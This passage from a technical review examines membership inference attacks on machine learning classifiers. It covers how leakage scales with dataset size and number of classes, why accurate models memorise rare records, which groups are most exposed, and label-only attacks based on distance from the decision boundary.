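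### Leakage in fine-tuned models

Tobaben and colleagues tested the law on a vision transformer, a common type of image network, which had been through training on the ImageNet-21k photographs. They kept the network fixed and trained only a new last layer. The private datasets were Patch Camelyon (tissue images in two classes), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, two sets of satellite and aerial images, and photographs of 37 breeds of pet. For each size of dataset they trained 257 models and attacked each one with LiRA, using the other 256 as shadow models. These are some of the median results over six repetitions:

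| Dataset | Examples per class | TPR at FPR 10% | TPR at FPR 1% | TPR at FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 91.0% | 66.0% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 32.2% | 15.1% | 8.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,048 | 14.8% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Patch Camelyon | 256 | 26.6% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| Patch Camelyon | 4,096 | 14.4% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Patch Camelyon | 65,536 | 10.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

The law predicts that TPR − FPR will fall 16-fold when the number of examples per class rises 256-fold, from 8 to 2,048. On CIFAR-10, this difference fell 17-fold at an FPR of 10% and 38-fold at an FPR of 0.1%. Leakage sometimes rose with more examples. On the pet photographs, doubling the examples per class from 8 to 16 raised the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 16% to 26%. The researchers chose the training settings separately for each dataset, which may explain some of this irregularity.

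They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms, with S for examples per class and C for the number of classes:

log₁₀(TPR − FPR) = a·log₁₀S + b·log₁₀C + constant.

R² is the share of the variation that such a line accounts for. The last column shows the result of applying the line, without refitting, to models built on ResNet-50, an older type of image network.

| FPR | Slope for examples per class (a) | Slope for classes (b) | R² | R² on ResNet-50 |
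|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.506 | 0.090 | 0.952 | 0.907 |
| 1% | −0.555 | 0.182 | 0.946 | 0.854 |
| 0.1% | −0.627 | 0.300 | 0.930 | 0.790 |

The slope for examples per class is almost exactly −½ at an FPR of 10% and gets steeper at lower FPRs, consistent with the exact formula. The line also predicted leakage well when the researchers trained both the last layer and FiLM layers, which are small sets of extra weights throughout the network.

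Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, compared eight attacks on similar models. Most weakened steadily as the number of examples per class increased, and LiRA was usually the strongest. The exception was the weight-based attack by Suri and colleagues, which assumes the attacker knows every training record except the one in question. On Patch Camelyon, its success fluctuated and then rose substantially with more data, ending well above LiRA's.

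The simple classifier shows why the law cannot cover such an attacker. The 1/√S factor arises because variation in the other records hides the one under attack. Someone who knows all the others can compute the class mean without x, compare it with the actual mean, and determine with certainty whether x was included, at any S. So a larger dataset protects x partly because the attacker doesn't know the other records. This does not explain why the attack improved with more data, which remains unclear.

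### Why more classes raise leakage

To isolate the effect of the number of classes, Tobaben and colleagues kept 32 examples per class and trained on random subsets of each dataset's classes. With the vision transformer, going from 2 to 64 classes of CIFAR-100 raised the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 3.5% to 21.1%. The rise was uneven, and on the aerial photographs leakage fell between 8 and 16 classes before rising again. With ResNet-50, however, every increase in the number of classes raised the median leakage on all five datasets with more than two classes and at all three FPRs.

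The simple classifier predicts that the number of classes has no effect on leakage, because it computes each class mean separately and the true means stay equally far apart however many there are. In a real last layer, training adjusts all the weights together, so a record pulls its own class's weights towards it and pushes the other classes' weights away. LiRA's score reflects both changes because it compares the confidence in the correct class with the confidence in all the rest. Real classes also get closer together as their number grows. A photograph of one dog breed is easy to tell from a photograph of a cat, but harder to tell from photographs of twenty other breeds. A model that has not trained on a confusable record tends to make a larger error on it, and in linear regression a larger error means a larger change when the record is added.

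Tobaben and colleagues did not test these explanations and left the separability of classes to later work. The number of weights is a less likely cause, because each new class adds S records along with its own weights, so the number of weights per record stays the same. The slope for classes is more than three times as steep at an FPR of 0.1% as at 10%, which suggests that extra classes mainly affect records that were already easy to detect.

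The choice of classes can matter almost as much as their number. With two classes and 32 examples of each, the TPR at an FPR of 10% ranged from 23% for pet breeds to 49% for CIFAR-10. This gap is almost as large as the one between 2 and 64 classes of CIFAR-100 (33% and 61%).

These results help to separate the effects of two changes in the purchase experiments of Truex and colleagues, where going from 10 classes to 100 also cut the average number of records per class from 1,000 to 100. By the fitted line, the two changes together would multiply TPR − FPR by about 3.9 at an FPR of 10%, with a factor of 3.2 from the smaller classes and 1.2 from the larger number of classes. At an FPR of 0.1%, those two factors are 4.2 and 2.0. Most of the 2018 effect may therefore have come from having fewer examples of each class, though the numbers will not carry over exactly because the line was fitted to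 fine-tuned image models and the purchase experiments used decision trees.

### Models trained from scratch

The line fails for networks that learn everything from the private data. Tobaben and colleagues could find only two suitable results for image classifiers, both from Carlini and colleagues. Here they are beside the predictions that the line's coefficients give:

| Dataset | Examples per class | FPR | Predicted TPR | Measured TPR |
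|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 250 | 10% | 29% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 250 | 0.1% | 8.5% | 27.6% |

Tobaben and colleagues suggest two reasons. A network trained from scratch has to learn all its weights from the private data, and Carlini and colleagues used a stronger version of LiRA that also queries flipped and shifted copies of each image.

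Bai and colleagues found that querying altered copies made almost no difference against models with a fine-tuned last layer, so using the stronger attack on both kinds of model would not close the gap. They also found that fine-tuning every layer of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 leaked about as much as training only the last layer. The number of weights trained on the private data therefore seems to matter less than whether the network starts with useful features.

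Two results for two datasets cannot show whether leakage in these networks follows a different power law or none at all. The derivation requires d to shrink towards zero as data are added, and Tobaben and colleagues point out that this may not happen in a large network trained from scratch. Aubinais and colleagues prove that when a model predicts a number and the labels contain continuous random noise, training it until the loss is almost zero makes the best attack almost certain to succeed, whatever the size of the dataset. This is because the model can match such labels only if it was trained on them. The theorem does not apply directly to CIFAR-10, where the class labels are not continuous, but it suggests that extra data protect people only when the model can no longer fit each record individually.

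Jebreel and colleagues found that measures against overfitting, or starting from a pretrained network, removed much of LiRA's advantage without reducing accuracy. They also found that the records LiRA flags at very low false positive rates change considerably between runs, although its overall ranking of records is more stable.

Evidence from other fields is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size either. In *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy*, Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2024) attacked networks that predict the properties of molecules. With 859 training molecules, the attacks typically identified between 9 and 26 of them without wrongly flagging any others, compared with 2 expected by chance. The detection rate fell as the datasets grew to 3,264, 48,837 and 137,853 molecules, and on the two largest only one of the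 two attacks beat chance. However, the datasets also differed in their tasks and mix of classes. Detection rates were also about two-thirds lower for networks that took each molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds than for networks that used other representations.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found that membership in a language model's training set becomes harder to infer as the set outgrows the model's capacity. However, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, found no steady trend between 50,000 and 10 million training examples.

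### The most exposed record

The figures so far are averages over a dataset. Tobaben and colleagues also measured the TPR of every Patch Camelyon record separately, at an FPR of 10%:

| Examples per class | Most exposed record | 99.9th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 77% | 43% | 22% |
| 32,768 | 65% | 30% | 15% |
| 65,536 | 49% | 19% | 11% |

The percentiles fell roughly as the theory predicts, with slopes between −0.48 and −0.57. The maximum fell more slowly, with a slope of −0.27, or −0.35 when fitted only to datasets with at least 32,768 examples per class.

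This does not necessarily contradict the theory, which describes one fixed record as the dataset grows. The maximum can belong to a different record each time, and a larger dataset has more records, one of which may be extremely unusual. Chance also inflates the maximum, because each TPR comes from only about 128 models trained on the record and the largest experiment covered some 262,000 records. A few records would therefore look exposed by luck at any dataset size. A TPR close to 100% also falls slowly at first, even when d drops a lot.

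Tobaben and colleagues calculated how much data would bring LiRA's success down to the limit set by differential privacy. With a privacy parameter ε of 1, that limit is a TPR of about 2.7 times the FPR (for low FPRs). LiRA's average TPR over records would meet it with about 160 examples per class at an FPR of 10%, 2,700 at 1% and 19,000 at 0.1%. The most exposed record would need about 7 million examples per class, even at an FPR of 10%.

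The figure of 7 million is probably too high. It is more than a hundred times the size of the largest dataset tested, and the line used to calculate it gives a TPR of about 70% at 65,536 examples per class, compared with the measured 49%. Starting from the measured value and using the slope of −0.35 gives about 700,000. Few private datasets have that many examples of each class either. Reaching the cap against LiRA would also not provide the guarantee itself, which holds even against an attacker who knows every other record.

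### Balance and entropy in tabular data

In an earlier study, *Data and Model Dependencies of Membership Inference Attacks*, Tonni, Vatsalan and colleagues (2020) reached a different conclusion about size. They varied one property at a time in three tabular datasets: shoppers' purchases, Texas hospital stays and the Adult census records. Each dataset had two classes and at most 16 features. The target was usually a small neural network with one hidden layer, and the attack used a single shadow model.

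- **Size.** Training the target on between 10,000 and 100,000 records (1,000 to 10,000 for Adult) had no clear effect on attack accuracy. More data for the shadow model raised accuracy from about 50% to almost 100%.
- **Class balance.** As the split between the classes approached 50:50, the lowest accuracy in 100 runs fell from about 70% to 50%.
- **Feature balance.** The lowest accuracy rose when some combinations of feature values were much more common than others. The paper's introduction gives the opposite direction.
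- **Number of features.** This had no visible effect.
- **Entropy.** Entropy measures how unpredictable the feature values are. Attack accuracy fell as it rose, though less on Adult.

The findings on size and number of features need not conflict with the theory. For a linear model with 16 features and 10,000 records, a typical d is about 0.04. Leakage is already so close to zero that a larger dataset could hardly reduce it, and going from 5 features to 16 would add very little.

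The other results are harder to trust. In every experiment, 75% of the records were members, so if the test records had the same mix, an attacker who always guessed "member" would be right 75% of the time. Most of the attack accuracies in the study lie between 50% and 75%. Tonni and colleagues also report attack accuracies of about 71% against five-layer networks whose training and test accuracy differed by less than 0.2 points. They conclude that overfitting is not necessary for leakage, but if the test records had that mix, these attacks did worse than always guessing "member".

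The power law also predicts a different effect of class imbalance. If 10,000 records are split 90:10 instead of 50:50, the small class has 1,000 records instead of 5,000, and its members leak about 2.2 times as much. The large class gains records, and its members leak about a quarter less. Average leakage falls by about 11%. Imbalance should therefore increase leakage for the minority class without raising the average, so an overall accuracy figure would not reveal the increase.

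On entropy, the theory points the other way. Aubinais and colleagues considered data that can take only certain distinct values, such as combinations of answers on a form, and asked how much the leakiest possible training method could reveal. If value number k has probability pₖ, the attacker's best advantage is proportional to

(sum over all values of √(pₖ(1 − pₖ))) / √n.

The sum measures diversity and broadly rises and falls with entropy. It is 10 for 101 equally common values, so a dataset of 10,000 records can give an advantage of at most about 0.04. With 10 times as many values, the limit would be about three times as high. Records in varied data have fewer duplicates, which makes their membership easier to detect. Truex and colleagues reasoned the same way.

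The two results concern different quantities. Tonni and colleagues averaged the entropy of single features, which can be high even when many records are identical, and they tested one weak attack on one type of network. Several properties also varied together in their measurements, with moderate correlations between most of them. The theorem gives an upper limit on leakage that holds for any model and training method, so it is the better guide to how diversity limits what an attacker can learn, although a particular network may leak far less.

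## Which records and groups are most exposed?

Records are most exposed when few others in the training data resemble them. A model can learn how to classify a typical record from the others, but it may get an unusual one right only by memorising that record's label. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that the most accurate models have to do this. If so, developers cannot fully remove this kind of leak without making the model less accurate on new cases.

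### Why accurate models memorise rare records

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, which are groups of records similar enough to share a label. The class "bird", for example, contains many species, photographed from different distances and against different backgrounds. The distribution of subpopulations is long-tailed, meaning that a few are common and many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a large share of the data.

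The argument has four steps:

1. A training set of n records will include many subpopulations exactly once. Feldman calls these records singletons.
2. If the other records give no clue to a singleton's label, a model can classify it correctly only by memorising it.
3. Memorising it helps with new data if the subpopulation is common enough, at around 1/n of the population, for more of its records to turn up. If the subpopulation is far rarer than that, memorising gains almost nothing.
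4. A single example does not reveal how common its subpopulation is. The most accurate strategy is therefore to memorise every singleton, including the useless outliers.

The same reasoning applies to some mislabelled records. The label of a mislabelled record may still be the model's best available guess if the record is the only one of its kind, but if it has many correctly labelled neighbours, the model can learn the right label from them.

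In Feldman's main example, 50,000 subpopulations follow Zipf's law, so the second most common is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. In a random sample of 50,000 records, about 17% are singletons. (By the same calculation, another 8% belong to subpopulations that appear twice.) A subpopulation that appears exactly once makes up 0.47/n of the population on average. With ten equally likely classes, a guess is wrong nine times in ten, so a model that memorises no singletons has a higher error rate than the best possible one, by about

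0.17n × 0.47/n × 0.9 ≈ 7 percentage points.

Even the best possible algorithm has an error rate of about 15% here, because some new records come from subpopulations absent from the training set.

The argument assumes that a singleton's label cannot be predicted from the rest of the data. A pretrained network often can predict it, because its features already connect unusual records to more familiar ones. This would help explain why fine-tuned image models leak less than models trained from scratch. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical results carry over to more typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also improve predictions on new combinations of rare features, a benefit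 that Feldman's model leaves out.

### Measuring memorisation

Feldman also introduced the memorisation score, which is how much training on a record raises the probability that the model classifies it correctly. For a single record, the score equals the attack advantage of the correctness rule. For a memorised singleton with ten equally likely classes, it is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

A record with a low memorisation score can still be exposed, because training on it may raise the model's confidence without changing the predicted class. The invented X-ray used earlier to explain LiRA, which had d = 2, would have a memorisation score of only 0.16 in a two-class model, but LiRA could reach an advantage of 0.68 on it.

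Measuring the score directly means retraining many times without each record in turn, which would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 records. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used far fewer runs. They trained 4,000 models on MNIST, 4,000 on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, giving each model a random 70% of the data. For each record, they compared the models that had trained on it with those that had not, so they could use the same models to score every record.

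Memorisation was common except on MNIST. About 32% of ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3, and 18,099 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-100 scored above 0.25. Images with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled, and those with scores near 0 were clearly typical.

Feldman and Zhang then tested whether the memorised images were useful. Removing the memorised 32% of ImageNet lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. The difference is modest, but if most memorised images had been mislabelled or useless, removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing random ones.

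The theory also predicts that many test images depend on one particular training image. The researchers looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of a correct prediction on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in a pair | Share of the test set | Test images that depend on only one training image |
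|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the CIFAR-100 training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. This is much stronger evidence than the ImageNet comparison because accuracy fell where the theory predicted it would.

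Some of the benefit is an artefact of how people collected the images. In pairs with an influence above 40 points, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the pairs fell below that level, and most of those showed similar but separate scenes.

Most of the memorisation took place in the networks' earlier layers. Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its earlier layers fixed, and retrained only the last layer on the 70% samples. Only 38 images then scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Leaving a record out of the last layer's training has little effect if the earlier layers have already adapted to it. This limits any leverage score that treats those layers as fixed.

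### Small groups and varied groups

A group can be more exposed than others because it has few members in the dataset, or because its members differ more from each other. Feldman's model can separate the two causes. He considered ten-class problems with Zipf-distributed subpopulations and calculated how much accuracy a classifier loses when memorisation scores are capped at 0.5. The shares of singletons below follow from his figures for the lowest possible error.

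| Group | Records | Subpopulations | Singletons | Accuracy lost under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50,000 | 5,000 | 2% | 1.5 points |
| Fewer records | 10,000 | 5,000 | 13% | 3.5 points |
| More varied | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12% | 3.1 points |

Cutting a group's records to a fifth exposes it almost as much as giving it five times as many subpopulations, because both leave fewer records of each kind. A large, varied group can therefore be as exposed as a small one. To separate the effect of group size from other causes in real data, an auditor can train on equal numbers of records from each group. Any difference that remains comes from how varied each group is and how easily the model can separate its classes.

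Truex, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability*, varied the share of automobile images in CIFAR-10's training data from 1% to 10%, the level at which all ten classes are equal in size. At 10%, the automobile images were less exposed than the average image, so the shape of their distribution reduced their exposure. At 5% or less, they were more exposed than average, and the difference grew as their share shrank. The kind of image stayed the same, so the change came from the size of the class.

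The same study attacked decision trees trained on the Adult dataset, where fewer than 25% of people earn more than $50,000. As the trees grew deeper and overfit more, attack accuracy rose more for this high-earning minority than for the dataset as a whole.

The largest differences came from a neural network trained on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs from the web. The network sorted faces into 22 classes based on race and gender.

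| Images | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 70.14% |
| Men | 68.18% |
| Women | 76.85% |
| White people | 62.77% |
| Racial minorities | 89.90% |

Group size alone cannot explain these results. Because the overall accuracy is an average of the groups' accuracies, we can infer that women made up about 23% of the images under attack and racial minorities about 27%. Despite these similar shares, attack accuracy differed by 9 points between women and men and by 27 points between racial minorities and white people. One likely reason is that the minority images were spread over many small classes, while the white faces were in only a few. Truex and colleagues did not test this by equalising the classes, so greater variety among the photographs of minorities may also have contributed.

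Overall figures can hide differences between groups as well as between individual records. Yaghini, Kulynych and colleagues (2019) note in *Disparate Vulnerability* that subgroups can be vulnerable even when an attack looks like random guessing over the whole population.

Running existing attacks separately on each subgroup can overestimate the differences in vulnerability between them, as Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) warn in the later version of *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*. Chance is one possible reason. Suppose an auditor tests ten groups, each with 50 members and 50 non-members, using an attack that guesses at random. The attack's accuracy within a group has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the highest and lowest of the ten groups will typically differ by about 15 points. Kulynych and colleagues still found significant differences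 between subgroups in realistic settings when they used a statistical method designed to avoid such errors.

More recently, *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found the same general pattern, with more leakage for minority subgroups on every dataset it tested. It attributes changes in a subgroup's risk partly to the effective number of records and to how separable the classes are, which correspond roughly to size and shape. Some methods for making a model fairer reduced the risk for particular subgroups, while others changed it unevenly, so making a model fairer does not necessarily improve privacy for the people it is meant to help.

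### The cost of preventing memorisation

If accurate learning depends on memorising rare records, limiting memorisation should reduce accuracy most on datasets with the largest share of rare records. Truex and colleagues measured how much accuracy neural networks lost when trained with differential privacy at ε = 10, a fairly weak guarantee. The table gives each loss as a share of the ordinary network's test accuracy. In two cases, the networks had first trained on the other CIFAR dataset.

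| Dataset | Attack accuracy without privacy | Test accuracy lost with privacy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 53.11% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.58% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 72.94% | 26.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.04% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 89.08% | 58.4% |

The five cases rank in the same order on both measures, so privacy protection had the largest downside for the networks that needed it most. Truex and colleagues did not report how well the attack worked against the private networks, so the table shows the downside of privacy protection but not the benefit.

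Private training also hurt small classes more. When automobiles made up 2% of CIFAR-10, it lowered the F1 score for that class much more than it lowered overall accuracy, even at ε = 1,000, where the privacy guarantee is almost meaningless. The comparison is imperfect because F1, which combines precision and recall, is a different measure from accuracy. Still, Feldman's model predicts this pattern, since a smaller class has more singletons.

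### The privacy onion effect

Deleting the most exposed records may not work as a remedy because of the privacy onion effect mentioned earlier. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues discovered the effect in 2022, when they deleted such records, retrained the model and found that the same attack now exposed others.

Suppose a hospital publishes the average of one measurement. For 99% of patients, the values have a variance of 1 around the mean. The other 1% lie ten units from the mean, half on each side, and contribute about half of the total variance of 1.99. If the hospital leaves them out, the variance falls to 1, and the leakage score of every remaining patient roughly doubles.

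Because the average squared distance is fixed, deleting outliers here only shifts the exposure to other people. A classifier has no such constraint, so deleting records may reduce its overall leakage. But records in a classifier's training data can protect each other. If two unusual X-rays are alike, a model trained on only one of them may still classify the other correctly. Deleting one leaves the other without that protection.

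Feldman's simplest model does not predict the full onion effect. In that model, the most exposed records are singletons, and deleting a singleton leaves every other subpopulation unchanged. Real subpopulations probably overlap, so that even a heavily memorised record helps the trained model classify less extreme records nearby.

A record's exposure depends on who else is in the data, so an audit of a dataset may no longer hold after some people leave it. A patient who asks a hospital to delete her record and retrain its model protects herself, but she may increase the risk to another patient with the same rare condition.

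### Does exposure belong to the record or to the model?

Different networks trained on the same dataset tend to memorise the same records. Feldman and Zhang compared ResNet-50 with ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and found that the sets of memorised images overlapped strongly. Memorisation scores differed more between networks whose accuracies differed more. Among networks of similar accuracy, the data seems to be the main factor determining which images are memorised.

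How much a record leaks depends heavily on the model. In *On the Vulnerability of Data Points Under Multiple Membership Inference Attacks*, Conti, Li and Picek (2025) used 40,000 records each from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Purchase-100. For each set-up, they randomly divided the records 20 or 40 times, trained a target model on each division and ran 77 attacks on each model. On Purchase-100, changing only the network's design lowered the average attack accuracy from 77.9% to 54.8%.

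They also measured how often the attacks correctly identified each record as a member, averaged over all the attacks and all the models trained on it. This rate was above 60% for about 45% of records. That cannot mean that nearly half the records were exposed, because the attacks were close to guessing on MNIST. An attack that labels everything a member would score 100% on every record, and the attacks in the study were generally right about members more often than about non-members. A record's attack advantage is this rate plus the rate of correct guesses when the record is a non-member, minus 1.

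Conti and colleagues also report that some attacks with an overall accuracy near 50% correctly identified certain members in every model trained on them, which was 8 to 12 models per record. This could be luck, because an attack that guesses at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row and would do so for about 40 of 40,000 records.

Their retraining experiments are more informative. They retrained the target models on the same data with a different random seed, and separately retrained the shadow and attack models. When the target was heavily overfitted, retraining it changed the records' measured exposure less than retraining the shadow and attack models did. Much of the apparent instability in who is exposed may therefore come from the attack. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) also found that different attacks detect different members, partly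 because they use different information. For instance, an attack based only on the loss does not use how the model divides its remaining confidence among the wrong classes. An auditor who runs only one attack can miss people another attack would identify.

Records that are harder to learn tend to be more exposed. In *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) saved networks every 10 epochs (passes through the data) over 400 epochs and used LiRA to estimate the attack advantage on each record at every stage. Records were more exposed if they took longer to learn or if the model remained uncertain about them because it had seen few similar examples. The correlation between this uncertainty and exposure was about 0.5 in the smallest of three networks and about 0.8 in the largest. A record's gradient size had almost no correlation with exposure,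 which fits the earlier finding that it usually predicts exposure less well than scores that also account for the rest of the data.

Among records with an estimated advantage of zero or less, the correlation was negative. Chen and colleagues suggest that difficult records in this group help the model to generalise instead of being memorised. Measurement error could also produce this result. The study used 20 shadow models, so each estimate compares roughly ten models trained with the record and ten trained without it. The standard error of each estimate can be as large as 0.22. If harder records have noisier estimates, they will have the most extreme values in both directions, and looking only at the negative estimates would make difficulty appear protective. This noise would not explain the main finding, which is the positive correlation across all records.

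Exposure often became apparent well before training ended. By epoch 150, more than 70% of the records exposed at the end already stood out for how much their estimated advantage had changed. This figure does not account for false alarms, so flagging every record would give 100%.

The records' exposure depended on the training method as well as their difficulty. Chen and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary gradient descent and with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. With ordinary training, up to 2.7% of low-risk records became highly exposed between one checkpoint and the next, compared with up to 0.9% with sharpness-aware minimisation.

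## Does a record's distance from the boundary reveal membership?

Most of the attacks described so far use the model's confidence scores, but many deployed models return only a class, such as "pneumonia", so an attacker needs another signal. One candidate is the record's distance from the decision boundary, which is how much the attacker must alter the record before the predicted class changes. Members tend to lie farther from the boundary than non-members, but the difference is large mainly in overfitted models. An attacker who measures the distance on only one model also cannot tell whether the record is far from the boundary because the model was trained on it or would have been far away anyway.

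### Distance as a stand-in for confidence

The link between distance and confidence is exact in a linear classifier. Logistic regression with two classes computes a score s = w·x + b, where x is the record, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. It predicts the positive class if s is above zero, with confidence 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The boundary is where s = 0, and the record's distance from it is

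distance = s / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. If ‖w‖ is 4, a record with s = 2 lies 0.5 from the boundary and gets 88% confidence, while one with s = 4 lies 1 from the boundary and gets 98%. The score s is also log(p/(1 − p)), the quantity that LiRA uses, so within one such model the distance gives the same ranking of records as the confidence. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, conjecture that the relationship roughly holds for deep networks too, because these behave almost linearly close to the data.

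The linear case also shows why training tends to push the boundary away from members. Suppose x belongs to the positive class and the model currently gives that class probability p. One step of gradient descent on x adds a multiple of (1 − p)x to the weights and the same multiple of (1 − p) to b. The score of x then rises in proportion to

(1 − p)(‖x‖² + 1),

and the score of any other record z changes in proportion to

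(1 − p)(x·z + 1).

The member gets the full push, while a non-member benefits only to the extent that it resembles members. The factor 1 − p means that records the model already classifies confidently have little effect. (Distance grows more slowly than the score, because the step usually lengthens w as well. Doubling w and b would make the model more confident about every prediction without moving the boundary at all.)

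An attacker who sees only the predicted class can estimate a record's distance from the boundary by searching for the nearest input that gets a different class. A cruder method is to add random noise to the record many times and count how often the predicted class stays the same. For a linear classifier, the share of noisy copies that keep their class is Φ(distance/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. That share is 84% if the distance is σ and 98% if it is 2σ.

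### The first label-only attacks

Two groups independently published attacks of this kind in 2020. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained neural networks on small samples from three image datasets and four tabular datasets, as earlier studies had done. They assigned misclassified records a distance of zero, so their attack includes the correctness rule. For the results in the table, the label-only attack searched for the boundary on the table's two image datasets and used random noise on the others.

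| Dataset | Correctness rule | Confidence attack | Label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| MNIST | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% |
| Texas hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchases | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Location check-ins | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Adult | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

The label-only attack came within four percentage points of the confidence attack in every comparison and beat it in two. Using the distance added 20 points to the correctness rule's accuracy on the purchase data, fewer than five on CIFAR-100, and none on Adult. The researchers report that their attacks detected nearly every member. If so, the label-only attack's 88.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 means that it misclassified about 24% of non-members as members, compared with 33% for the correctness rule.

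Li and Zhang, in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, attacked networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs and faces. For a network trained on 1,500 CIFAR-10 images, their distance attack had an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.866 for an attack on the confidence scores and 0.705 for the correctness rule. On faces, the respective AUCs were 0.862, 0.755 and 0.665.

They also measured the distances directly. In their most extreme CIFAR-10 model, which was trained on only 100 images, the average distance was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members. Much of this tenfold difference probably comes from misclassified images, which the attack assigns a distance of zero. The correctness rule had an AUC of 0.815 on that model, which implies a gap of 63 points between training and test accuracy, so at least 63% of non-members were misclassified. If the average includes those zeros,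 the correctly classified non-members had an average distance of about 0.3, still less than a third of the members' average.

A second measurement gave smaller differences. Li and Zhang computed the certified radius, a guaranteed lower limit on a record's distance from the boundary for a version of the model that averages its predictions over random noise. Members had the larger average radius in 23 of 24 comparisons, but the difference was often slight. With 3,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the averages were 0.139 for members and 0.120 for non-members, and with 500 images they were almost identical.

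Both groups used their attacks to test MemGuard, a defence that alters a model's confidence scores but leaves the predicted class unchanged. MemGuard reduced the confidence-based attacks to roughly random guessing. It had no effect on the label-only attacks, because changing the scores does not move the decision boundary, which contains much of the same information.

In *LDL*, Rajabi, Sahabandu and colleagues (2022) tried to hide the distances instead. Their defence adds noise to each query and averages the model's predictions, so that changes of similar size are needed to flip the predicted class of members and non-members. It made label-only attacks less successful on all seven datasets they tested, without retraining the model. Each record's influence on the trained weights stays the same, so the defence hides a difference that training has already created, as MemGuard does.

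### Nearly equal distances in more accurate models

Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, reached a very different conclusion. They attacked nine combinations of dataset and network, many of them accurate models trained by others. They gave the attacker full access to each model and the true membership of up to 80% of the images. They also reported separate results for images that the model classified correctly, where the correctness rule cannot help the attacker.

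On those images, attacks based on distance were 49% to 53% accurate. In a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 94% test accuracy, the average distance was 51.3 for members and 50.3 for non-members, with a standard deviation of about 15. (These distances are on a different scale from Li and Zhang's.) In five of the nine models, the non-members were slightly farther from the boundary.

False alarms were frequent even when the attacker used confidence scores. The confidence attack wrongly labelled 87% of non-members as members on the same ResNet, and 39% to 65% on three CIFAR-100 networks. Rezaei and Liu point out that precision can hide a high false-alarm rate. On one CIFAR-100 network, 87% of the records labelled as members were members when members outnumbered non-members by five to one, but only 21% were when the ratio was reversed.

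Overfitting explains part of the disagreement. The correctness rule's accuracy implies that the CIFAR-100 model of Choquette-Choo and colleagues had a gap of 67 points between training and test accuracy, while the ResNet's gap was under six points. The treatment of misclassified images explains another part, because the results reported for the 2020 attacks included the correctness rule's successes.

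Rezaei and Liu's estimate of distance may also have been too crude to detect a real difference. They followed the gradient of the loss until the class changed, and they acknowledge that a more accurate method might reveal more. Their average distances on CIFAR-10 are almost the same for three very different networks, and in the ResNet they are almost the same for correctly and wrongly classified images. A good measure of distance to the boundary would be unlikely to produce these results.

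Another of their results suggests that some membership information was available. They measured how steeply the loss changes as the image changes, and this slope tends to be larger near the boundary. An attack using the slope on images that a CIFAR-100 DenseNet classified correctly was 70% accurate and mislabeled only 6% of non-members as members.

In *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, Xu (2023) separates these explanations better by running the older distance attack on random images, then on correctly classified images only.

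| Dataset | Training images | AUC, all images | AUC, correctly classified | TPR at 1% FPR, correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
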